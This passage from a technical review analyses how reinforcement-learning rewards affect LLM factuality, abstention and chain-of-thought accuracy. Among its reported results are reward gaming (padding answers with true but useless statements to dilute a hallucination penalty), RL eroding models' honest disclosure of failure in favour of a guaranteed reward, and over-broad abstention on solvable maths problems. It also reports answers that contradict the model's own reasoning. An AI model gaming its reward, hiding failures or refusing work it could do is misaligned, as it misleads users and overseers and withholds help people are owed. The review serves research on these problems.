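The finding is weaker than it looks. The questions come from BOBA, a dataset that Hu and colleagues use for maths training, so the "facts" may have little to do with names and dates. A model that is right half the time will also often correct a wrong answer on a second try, even if the surrounding text did not mislead it.

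If the model usually knows the truth, its errors should vary from one attempt to the next, and agreement between attempts can be used in place of evidence. GRPO already produces a group of outputs for every question, here eight. SSC-GRPO has the model compare each reasoning step with the other seven chains of thought. A chain that supports the step adds to the step's consistency score, and one that contradicts it subtracts from the score. Chains that reached the right answer have a weight of 0.8, and the others have a weight of 0.2.

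The consistency score changes the advantage only slightly. For a step whose score is $z$ standard deviations above the average of its own chain, the method multiplies the output's advantage by

$$w = 1 + 0.05\,z \quad \text{if } A > 0, \qquad w = 1 - 0.05\,z \quad \text{if } A < 0$$

and limits $w$ to between 0.8 and 1.2. In an output with an advantage of +0.8, a step one standard deviation above the average gets 0.84. In an output with −0.8, it gets −0.76. FSPO would turn the −0.8 into +0.8.

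Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 85.4% on MATH-500 with these settings and 82.8% when they raised the factor from 0.05 to 0.2. Without the scaling and the limits, training collapsed and the model scored 76.0%, below the untrained model's 78.0%.

With the gentle settings, SSC-GRPO beat plain GRPO on HaluEval-QA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA for all three models, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The share of solutions that failed on a fact the model knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. The additional comparisons made each training step take 43% to 46% longer than with plain GRPO.

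The verdicts are noisy. Hu and colleagues checked the Qwen models' judgements against GPT-4.1's and found that about a quarter of the "contradictions" were wrong. A more basic weakness is that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time. If all eight chains of thought give 1936 as the year of Marie Curie's death, the false date gets the highest possible consistency score, and the method reinforces it more strongly than a true statement that appears in only half of them.

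## Combining claim checking with verifiable-answer rewards

Developers who add a reward for factual accuracy still want the model to be good at maths and code, so they have to decide how to combine this reward with rewards for verifiable answers. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this.

- Sequential training: the model finishes its maths and code training, then trains on factual prompts with a claim verifier. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* did this with Qwen3 models.
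- Mixed training: one run contains both kinds of problem, and each kind has its own reward. FSPO used mixed data, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* mixed maths, trivia and long answers.
- Summed rewards: a single answer earns one reward for matching the known solution and another for the truth of its content. VERITAS works this way, and so does the training of Baichuan-M3, a medical model.

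All three have to deal with the same conflict, because the rewards they combine disagree about abstention.

### What each reward pays for "I don't know"

Suppose a model has a guess that is right with probability $q$. The correct-or-zero reward always favours guessing, which earns $q$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The binary retrieval-augmented reward always favours abstaining, which earns 1, while the guess earns about $q$ on average, so only the KL penalty discourages the model from abstaining. A three-way reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer gives the guess an expected reward of $2q - 1$, so guessing is better than abstaining when $q$ is above one half.

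In general, if a reward pays $c$ for a right answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer, answering pays when

$$q > \frac{a - w}{c - w}$$

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-or-zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct-or-zero, with 0.1 for abstaining | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Three-way | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never) |

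On short questions, adding the correct-or-zero reward to the binary retrieval-augmented one gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the three-way reward plus 1, and the extra 1 makes no difference because GRPO only compares answers with each other. Summing the two rewards with equal weight is therefore equivalent to using the three-way reward. If the factual reward has a weight of $\lambda$, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

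*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested whether GRPO follows this kind of rule. The model receives a reward of $b$ for choosing an option that needs no check, or $r$ for choosing one that passes a check, which happens with probability $p$. The checked option should survive training when $pr/b$ is above 1. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could either answer a school maths problem, which it got right about 70% of the time, or say "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward. The other experiments used a logic task and a bug-finding task. Across seven conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly choosing the guaranteed reward. The checked option also survived in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because the model got better at the task during training.

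Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they report that the division moves the threshold. For example, when the reward for abstaining is 0.1, an "I don't know" in a group with seven wrong answers scores only 0.1 more than they do. The division turns this into an advantage of 2.65, the same as a right answer gets among seven wrong ones. Averaged over the possible results of the other seven attempts, abstaining stays favourable until $q$ reaches about 0.25 instead of 0.1. The three-way reward is symmetrical, so its threshold stays at 0.5.

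### TruthRL's three-way reward

TruthRL (Wei et al.) uses this three-way reward and compares it with a "binary" reward that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstention. Under GRPO, the binary reward is equivalent to giving 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

They trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other question-answering sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers from the total.

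| Documents | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| None | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| None | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Retrieved | Untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Retrieved | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Retrieved | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention, but without documents it also made the model give wrong answers more often than before training. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds, with slightly lower accuracy than the binary reward. With documents, the binary model attempted about 37 more questions per 100 than the three-way model, and the totals imply that it got only about 8 of them right. Without documents, it attempted about 48 more and got about 6 right. The three-way model therefore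 mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. On CRAG with documents, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5 (a threshold of 0.25), 24.0% with a reward of 0, and 33.7% with a reward of +0.5 (a threshold of 0.75). Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and 1 right one, while raising it from 0 to +0.5 removed about 3.6 wrong answers and 6 right ones. As the arithmetic predicts, the answers the model gave up were more likely to be right as the threshold rose.

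The paper attributes the result to the mix of answers in each GRPO group. It says that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions encourage abstaining, while a group with at least one right answer discourages it. The second claim isn't quite correct. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.625, so the abstention still scores above average. An abstention scores below average only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same one-half rule applied to the group.

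The reward depends on a reliable judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule, the model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording lowers the measured success rate, and when that rate falls below one half, the model gets more reward on average by abstaining.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for "I don't know" on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This resembles Song, Shi and Zhao's use of unanswerable maths problems, except that these questions do have answers. The added reward reduced the binary version's wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% but didn't improve the three-way version. Wei and colleagues suggest that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model changed.

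All of these questions have short answers. TruthRL shows how to restore abstention when the whole response is a single answer that is right or wrong, but a biography with 30 claims would need a separate decision about whether to abstain on each one.

### Factual training after maths and code

The Qwen3 models in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* had already finished their reasoning training, so the experiment shows how later factual training affects other skills. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two maths and two programming tests. Minerva contains graduate-level science problems, and HumanEval and MBPP require writing short programs.

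| Test | Qwen3-8B, before | Binary reward | VeriScore reward | Qwen3-4B, before | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| Minerva | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 86.1 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| MBPP | 67.4 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 65.7 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all four tests with the binary reward, and Qwen3-4B lost up to 0.9 points on three of them. Most of these changes are probably noise. The gain from 80.7% to 82.3% on Minerva, for example, is about four of its 272 problems. The team suggests that factual training has little effect on maths and code because the training prompts overlap little with those tasks.

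The team stopped training when any score fell by more than 10%, which also limits how much damage could appear here. The maths and code scores stayed far from that limit, which is somewhat reassuring. Training in this set-up did lower scores in one case, when the reward from a judge of overall quality reduced Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 92.8% to 88.1%. The results support the claim that closely monitored factual training can preserve maths and code performance, but they don't show what would happen in a longer or unmonitored run.

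The same training had a large effect on short factual questions, although the training prompts came from ordinary chats. PopQA has questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The team told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The figures for correct answers, and for abstention before training, are calculated from the ones the team published.

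| Test | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | about 20% | 71.2% | about 8% | 22.3% |
| PopQA | After | about 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | Before | about 49% | 50.0% | about 1% | 49.4% |
| GPQA | After | about 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

On PopQA, Qwen3-8B abstained on about 47 more questions per 100 and lost 2 or 3 right answers. It would have lost about 10 if it had chosen those questions at random from the ones it used to attempt. It was less selective on GPQA, where about 5 of the 26 additional abstentions replaced right answers.

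When the team made the models answer every question, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed with training, going from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. So the model had learned when to hold back an answer, while its knowledge stayed about the same.

The model still attempted 45% of PopQA, so the KL penalty or the point when training stopped must have kept it from abstaining on every question. The VeriScore reward also reduced wrong answers on PopQA, to 43.6% for Qwen3-8B but only to 73.0% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 46.6% under the binary reward.

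TruthRL also tests how factual training affects maths. After the model was trained only on CRAG questions, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. But a model fine-tuned with R-Tuning, which teaches it to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4%. So factual training can destroy maths performance if the model learns to abstain too broadly, even when the training includes no maths.

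### Whether later maths training undoes the gains

No published study seems to have given a model factual training with a claim verifier, trained it again on maths, and counted its false claims before and after. If the binary reward mainly taught Qwen3-8B when to hold back, a second round of training that gives zero for anything but a correct answer would work against that, since Song, Shi and Zhao found that such training makes models refuse less.

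Research on forgetting in general is more encouraging. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning damages earlier skills much less than fine-tuning does, mainly because the model trains on its own outputs. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small reinforcement learning run raised GSM8K from 44.8% to 47.2% and left TruthfulQA at 29.0%. But the TruthfulQA score was already low, and the test doesn't measure abstention or long answers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) adds that low forgetting doesn't show that sequential training works as well as joint training.

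Whether a habit survives may depend on how much the later reward works against it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) trained models on puzzles with a task reward and no KL penalty, and concludes that their willingness to disclose failure is unstable under reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov got a better result by changing the order of rewards in their logic task. They first rewarded a model only for answers that pass the check, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, and then added the guaranteed reward. At the original success rate, the guaranteed option would have had a slightly higher average reward, but at 77% the checked option did. In three runs, the model continued to give the honest answer at least 67% of the time. When the same model was trained with the final rewards from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%. In a further test, the guaranteed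 option had a slightly higher average reward even at the improved success rate, and the model still gave the honest answer 83% of the time at the end of training.

An established habit may therefore persist under a mildly unfavourable reward. A correct-or-zero reward is a harsher test because abstaining always scores zero. The KL penalty could help if developers use the factually trained model as the reference model, but that also needs testing.

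### Both kinds of problem in one run

Mixed training avoids the question of order, since both rewards apply throughout. The team behind *Enhancing Reliability*, from Peking University and Xiaomi, published the most complete example in December 2025. It trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, both reasoning models, on three kinds of task:

- short questions, including trivia and maths problems, with a quarter of the maths problems made unanswerable;
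- questions about a long text in the prompt, where the answer has to stay faithful to the text;
- open-ended questions with no text in the prompt, written from trivia questions that MiMo answered correctly only some of the time.

A short answer receives a reward of 1 if it is right, 0.1 if it is a refusal, 0 if it is wrong and −0.2 if its format is unreadable. A long answer receives 1 if a language-model judge finds that the reference documents support every claim, and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for faulty formatting and up to 0.2 for saying too little.

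This reward gives a refusal 0.1 on a question with a short answer, but a refusal should earn about 0.8 on a question that calls for a long answer. It contains no unsupported claims, so it keeps that score even with the full deduction for saying too little. A detailed answer therefore does better on average only if it has a more than 80% chance of containing no unsupported claims. This is consistent with the team's human evaluation, in which the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography requests and the trained MiMo about 20%.

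The table shows results before and after training. All values are percentages except the claim counts. In this version, the judge also checked a summary of the chain of thought.

| Measure | MiMo-7B-RL | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths problems refused | 40.6 → 84.4 | 5.5 → 74.2 |
| TriviaQA, correct | 36.5 → 45.9 | 33.7 → 45.4 |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5 → 27.9 | 65.9 → 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1 → 14.2 | 70.6 → 13.0 |
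| AIME 2024, correct | 49.2 → 65.0 | 62.5 → 62.5 |
| AIME 2025, correct | 39.2 → 52.5 | 50.0 → 47.5 |
| Biographies, claims supported | 19.1 → 27.2 | 28.7 → 75.7 |
| Biographies, claims per answer | 19.7 → 11.3 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact, claims supported | 84.7 → 91.2 | 89.9 → 97.3 |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 23.3 → 15.9 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

Wrong answers to short questions fell sharply on both models, and correct answers on TriviaQA rose, though some of the training questions came from TriviaQA. In MiMo's run, the share of wrong TriviaQA answers dropped within about 40 steps, and accuracy began to rise only after that.

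The long answers became more precise, but on LongFact they also lost many supported claims. Multiplying the two LongFact rows shows that Qwen3-4B's supported claims fell from about 20.3 to 14.3 per answer, while its unsupported claims fell from about 2.3 to 0.4. MiMo lost about five supported claims and two unsupported ones per answer. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. The team tried a bonus for making as many claims as the untrained model, which restored some length but gave the lowest accuracy of the options tested.

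The maths results are mixed, even though the run included maths problems. MiMo improved by 13 to 16 points on AIME. Qwen3-4B stayed level in one year's competition and lost 2.5 points in the other. When the judge checked only the final answer, it lost 7.5 and 6.7 points. The team suspects that its maths data were worse than the data Alibaba had used, and that Qwen3 forgot some of what it knew. Refusals could also have lowered its scores, because a model that gets a reward of 0.1 for giving up on a hard problem loses its small chance of solving it. The paper concludes that training a model to refuse has no negative effect on other tasks, but its AIME scores for Qwen3-4B don't support this. It includes no run with only the maths data or only the factual data, so we can't tell which data caused which change.

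The refusal results depend on the instruction to say "I don't know." In another experiment, the team included it in only half of the training prompts and removed it from all the test prompts, and the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to follow the instruction, and the team recommends that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also used an instruction when it measured abstention on PopQA and GPQA, so those rates may not carry over to ordinary use either.

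In mixed training, the reward for one kind of problem can also change how the model behaves on the other. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding task, half of the programs were correct. The models got a guaranteed reward for calling a program correct, but calling it buggy earned a reward only if they gave an input that made it fail. When the expected reward for finding a bug was three times the guaranteed reward, the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. The large reward on buggy programs had changed their verdicts on correct ones. Similarly, a large reward for abstaining on factual questions in a mixed run could lead the model to give up on solvable maths problems.

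Replacing the claim verifier with trivia questions that give a reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise looks like a poor choice. Atmakuru and Goyal found that this kind of training makes models absorb their own false statements, and that two passes through the TriviaQA questions improved test accuracy by only 3.2 points on average.

### Both signals for one answer

Summing the two rewards works only when an answer has both a final result to match and claims to check. A maths solution contains few claims that can be checked by search, and a biography has no final answer. Summing suits factual questions that take several steps, which is where FSPO and VERITAS applied it.

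When the two rewards are added together, the model can make up for a loss on one with a gain on the other. This is a risk for FSPO, whose sentence scores count as much as the answer, while VERITAS keeps its bonuses small. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) combine an outcome reward with credit for each step in *FaithRL*, a different method from Nie and colleagues' of the same name. Their FaithRL penalises unsupported steps while preserving valid partial reasoning. They report fewer hallucinations with equal or better accuracy on several models.

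*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, describes how adding the two rewards together fails in long answers. The simplest version subtracts the hallucination rate from the reward for doing the medical task well, so the model can lower that rate by padding, as it can under the claim-counting reward. If 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 30 true but useless statements cuts the rate from 20% to 5%, and both errors remain. This is especially risky in medical answers, where one wrong dose matters however many correct sentences surround it.

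Baichuan's remedy is to scale the factual penalty with the task reward along an S-shaped curve, and to clean up the checker's verdicts before using them. If the curve rises with the task reward, a poor answer loses little for its errors, so the model gains most by first improving on the medical task. The penalty grows once the answer is good enough to be worth correcting. This mimics sequential training within a single reward, except that each answer moves to the next stage when its own task reward is high enough.

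### What developers disclose

The companies that sell the leading reasoning models have published little about how they combine these rewards, and OpenAI hasn't described the rewards behind GPT-5. In Wei and colleagues' tests, averaged over four question sets, GPT-5 got about 65% right and 28% wrong and abstained on about 7%, while o3 got about 67% right and 33% wrong and hardly ever abstained. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained with the three-way reward got fewer wrong than either, 21%, but also got fewer right, about 51%. Like o3, GPT-5 still seems to answer such questions even when it is much less than 50% likely to be right.

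xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) is slightly more forthcoming. It states that the company aimed part of the model's post-training at factual errors on information-seeking prompts. It also says that xAI used strong reasoning models as automatic judges for qualities with no checkable answer, naming style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It doesn't say whether those judges looked up claims. VentureBeat reports that the share of claims with errors fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1 on prompts from real users, and from 9.89% to 2.97% on biographies. Both figures are for the non-reasoning mode with web search switched on, so they don't show how often Grok 4.1 makes false claims when it reasons from memory.

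## Whether chains of thought become more or less factual

Chen and colleagues' reward and the binary retrieval-augmented reward both score only the final answer, so better long answers don't show that the reasoning behind them has become any truer. "More factual" can also mean different things when it describes a chain of thought:

- the claims in the reasoning are true;
- the answer follows from the reasoning;
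- the model can tell which of its claims are doubtful.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, in its chain of thought about Marie Curie, a model might wrongly give 1936 as the year of her death but add that the date is uncertain, and then leave the year out of its answer.

An answer can improve even if the reasoning does not become more factual. If a chain of thought contains 40 claims and 20 are true, its precision is 50%. If the model uses 12 of those claims in its answer and 11 are true, the answer's precision is 92%. A reward computed only from the answer can raise the answer's precision by training the model to choose true claims more often. It also puts some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because an answer that takes most of its claims from the chain of thought scores higher when those claims are true, and GRPO then reinforces the whole output,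 including the reasoning.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports. They separate unsupported premises, invalid inferences and mismatches between reasoning and answer, and add categories for errors that later steps reuse and for failures in choosing what to do.

### How much of the reasoning is false

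Atmakuru and Goyal counted false statements in the reasoning of the six models they trained. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check the reasoning against web sources for TriviaQA, and against the original text for the questions about stories and articles. The table shows the share of reasoning sentences that contained a false statement.

| Model | Stories and articles | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 42% |
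| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49% | 29% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54% | 39% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 55% | 46% |

These rates are high, and they would be higher if the count excluded sentences that state no facts, such as "Wait". However, the figures include guesses that the model later withdrew, and they depend on the judgement of a fairly small model.

Chemistry allows a stricter check, because a molecule's structure settles whether many statements about it are true. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) extracts such statements from the reasoning of four released models and compares them with the structures. Even the most faithful of the four fabricated about 14% of its claims, which only a check of the reasoning revealed. The researchers' own verification-grounded model fabricated 4.3%. Reasoning can apparently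 become much more factual when developers aim for that and have a reliable checker, though the comparison is between different models.

Neither set of figures compares one model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from methods that reward the reasoning directly. Li and Ng found that FSPO's sentences had a higher average factual score than plain GRPO's, though the scores may have come from the same classifier that supplied the reward. In TruthRL's tests, a reward for the answer alone raised a judge's score for the reasoning. Both methods trained on questions with short answers. No published study seems to have counted the true and false claims in a model's reasoning for long answers before and after training it with a claim verifier.

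The opposite idea, that better reasoning makes a model less factual, has not been cleanly tested either. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions showing that a specific intervention both improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable about facts.

### What changed in Chen and colleagues' model

When Chen and colleagues trained their model on the claim-counting reward, its chains of thought and answers both grew sharply longer at first, then levelled off and fluctuated. They suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and then refined its reasoning and wording to gain precision and relevance.

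They also had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the strategies in 3,920 chains of thought from the trained model. Synthesis, summary, explanation, definition and comparison stood out. In NaturalThoughts, a collection of reasoning mostly about maths and code, the common strategies were self-verification, exploration, calculation and backtracking. This contrast doesn't show that training changed the model's strategies, because the researchers didn't compare the model with itself before training. Questions about aquifers or screens may call for more summary and less calculation.

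The analysis covers length and strategy but not whether the claims in the reasoning were true. The team ran VeriScore only on the answers. Checking a few thousand chains of thought as well would have been practical, because the team's fast version of VeriScore took under 5 seconds per answer, against about 2 minutes for the original. Without that check, the 23-point gain in the precision of the answers could come from truer reasoning, better selection of claims, or both.

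The strategies that Chen and colleagues single out weakly suggest that the model did not improve mostly by writing down doubtful claims and then withdrawing them. If it had, self-verification and backtracking should feature prominently, and they are not among those strategies. But a model can also leave out a doubtful claim without writing that it is doing so.

### Answers that don't match the reasoning

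Yao and colleagues examined wrong answers to short questions and described two failures. In flaw repetition, the model keeps trying what look like new approaches but follows the same flawed line of thought each time, often until it runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero, for example, tried to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, wrote the same invented quotation again and again, and never gave an answer. In think–answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning. A distilled model reasoned that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, noted that it wasn't fully confident, and then answered "Fred Hager". (Jazz histories usually credit the band to Jelly Roll Morton, so the reference answer, Keppard, looks wrong too, but the mismatch is real.)

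Qwen3-32B judged how often each failure occurred. The table gives the share of each model's wrong answers.

| Training | Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DeepMath-Zero | 17.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
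| Fine-tuning alone (distillation) | R1-Distill-Qwen | 9.7% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |

The model with the full pipeline had the fewest failures of both kinds, and only DeepMath-Zero had mismatches at a notable rate. Because the paper tested only one model per pipeline, the differences could come from the models' size or training data. It is also unclear which distilled model was tested, since the text names the 32B version and the table names the 7B version.

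More importantly, the two failures explain few of the wrong answers. Even for DeepMath-Zero, at least three quarters of the wrong answers showed neither. On TriviaQA it got about 66 questions in 100 wrong, and the two failures account for at most 12 or 13 of those. If it had answered those 12 or 13 as accurately as the model it started from, it would have recovered about 7 points of its 20-point loss. In most cases the model reached a false answer in its reasoning and then reported it faithfully.

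Controlled training gives some support to the idea that the pipeline matters. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much an answer depends on the reasoning by cutting the chain of thought short at successive points and checking how the model's prediction changes. It also measures whether an outside verifier reaches the same answer from the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not guarantee either property. Supervised training on a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures substantially, and both kept rising during reinforcement learning. The tasks were puzzles, and the paper's hypothesis is that models could solve some of them without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

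Other work also finds a loose link between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a paper on judging image quality, summarises earlier findings that post-training weakens the link. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that models often settle on an answer well before the chain of thought ends, and the remaining text can't change it.

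These measures suit questions with a single answer. In a long answer, some mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is desirable, because a claim verifier should reward a model for leaving out doubtful claims. Mismatch is harmful when the answer includes a claim that the reasoning never mentioned or had already rejected, and none of these studies counts such claims.

### Calibration-Aware Generation

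*Only Say What You Know* presents Calibration-Aware Generation, a fine-tuning method that trains a model to leave its doubtful claims out of the answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, which the researchers picked by trying several values. GPT-5 then rewrites the answers to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, keeping the style and adding no new information.

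In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average VeriScore factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

The model is then fine-tuned on 5,000 such examples and has to supply the labels itself, without a search engine. This is hard for small models, so they get a second stage, in which they write their own labelled reasoning and answers to 3,000 questions and training moves their word choices towards those of a larger model from the same family. Qwen3-8B's $F_1$ score rose from 65.6 to 69.1 with the first stage and to 70.6 with the second. Qwen3-4B's rose from 60.6 to 63.2 and then to 66.1. $F_1$ also depends on detail, so these scores are not comparable with the 79.8%.

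The first stage does nothing to make the reasoning more factual. Its examples keep every step, including the false ones, because the researchers want the model to go on exploring as before. Consistent with this design, the full method shortened the Qwen3 models' reasoning by only 3% to 13%, far less than it shortened their answers.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained one version without the labels and another with the labels but the original answers. The table shows the average $F_1$ over five tests.

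| Model | Untrained | Labels only | Rewritten answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 65.0 | 67.8 | 71.8 |

For Qwen3-14B, learning to label its doubts added half a point when the answers didn't act on those doubts. Rewritten answers without labels added about 2 points, and combining the two added 5.6. Some of Llama's gains may again come simply from learning to reason.

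In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether the labels affect the answer by flipping them at random before the model answered. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter, so the model was using the labels to decide how much to include. On biographies and FAVA, the labels also matched VeriScore's verdicts better than the judgements of an untrained model of the same size did.

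### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Models without this training often express doubt in their reasoning and then answer with confidence. The *FlagEval Findings Report* found inconsistencies of this kind in all the reasoning models it tested. Claude Sonnet 4 used its doubts better than most. It abstained on about 15% of the questions with thinking on and 7.7% with thinking off, though the test had only 39 questions, so the difference is about three questions. Where only the thinking mode abstained, the reasoning usually began with a reminder to be careful because the question might need a search, but such reminders didn't always lead to an abstention.

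*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that don't exist, found a similar split. Reasoning models were more likely than non-reasoning models to abstain when the prompt was about whether something exists, but they failed substantially more often on the other types of prompt. They seem to recognise a made-up thing when the question is whether it exists, but to write about it anyway when its existence is assumed. More thinking didn't make this worse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, although the comparison is less clean because its reasoning at the higher levels tended to run past the length limit.

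The probe figures from Yao and colleagues are unusable, so the best evidence that training can improve this kind of self-knowledge is behavioural. It comes from the labels above and the PopQA results, where Qwen3-8B became much better at choosing which questions to skip.

### Whether false steps lead to wrong answers

False claims in the reasoning might matter little if the model discards them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning affects answers to short factual questions, which usually don't require working through steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched on and off, all recalled more facts with it on. The gain was often larger when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right, so thinking gave the models access to answers that they almost never produced without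 it.

Part of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people and things. With real reasoning, accuracy was about 28% and 57%, so filler provided most of the gain on a single attempt. Some of this gain may come from the thinking mode itself, but a single "Let me think." helped less than the full length, which suggests that the additional computation matters. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

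The rest of the benefit comes from the facts in the chain of thought. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with thinking off. The model did considerably better with the list than with meaningless text of the same length. For instance, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave the wrong name without thinking and the right one when it had a list of the other kings. Over many attempts, the facts accounted for most of the gain from reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise concludes that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they already store.

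If true facts in a chain of thought help a model reach the right answer, false ones might make a wrong answer more likely. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a search engine to check every fact in 100 chains of thought per question. They then compared the chains without errors with those that had at least one false fact.

| Test | Right answers, all facts true | Right answers, at least one false |
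|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably cause much of this gap, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the surrounding facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore also compared the two kinds of chain within each question. They plotted the model's accuracy on each question when the chain contained a false fact against its accuracy when the chain didn't. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. With a slope of 0.84, and if the line passes through zero, a model that gets a question right half the time without false facts in its reasoning would get it right about 42% of the time with one.

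The true effect may be smaller. Some of the shares come from as few as ten chains of thought, so they are noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference. Another of the paper's results also suggests a smaller effect. When Gekhman and colleagues simulated picking only chains of thought that recalled facts, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Requiring all the facts to be true added only another 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

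A wrong answer could also cause the false facts, if a model settles on the answer early and then writes claims that fit it. Inserting false facts into reasoning that had none would distinguish the two explanations, but this experiment only observed what the model wrote.

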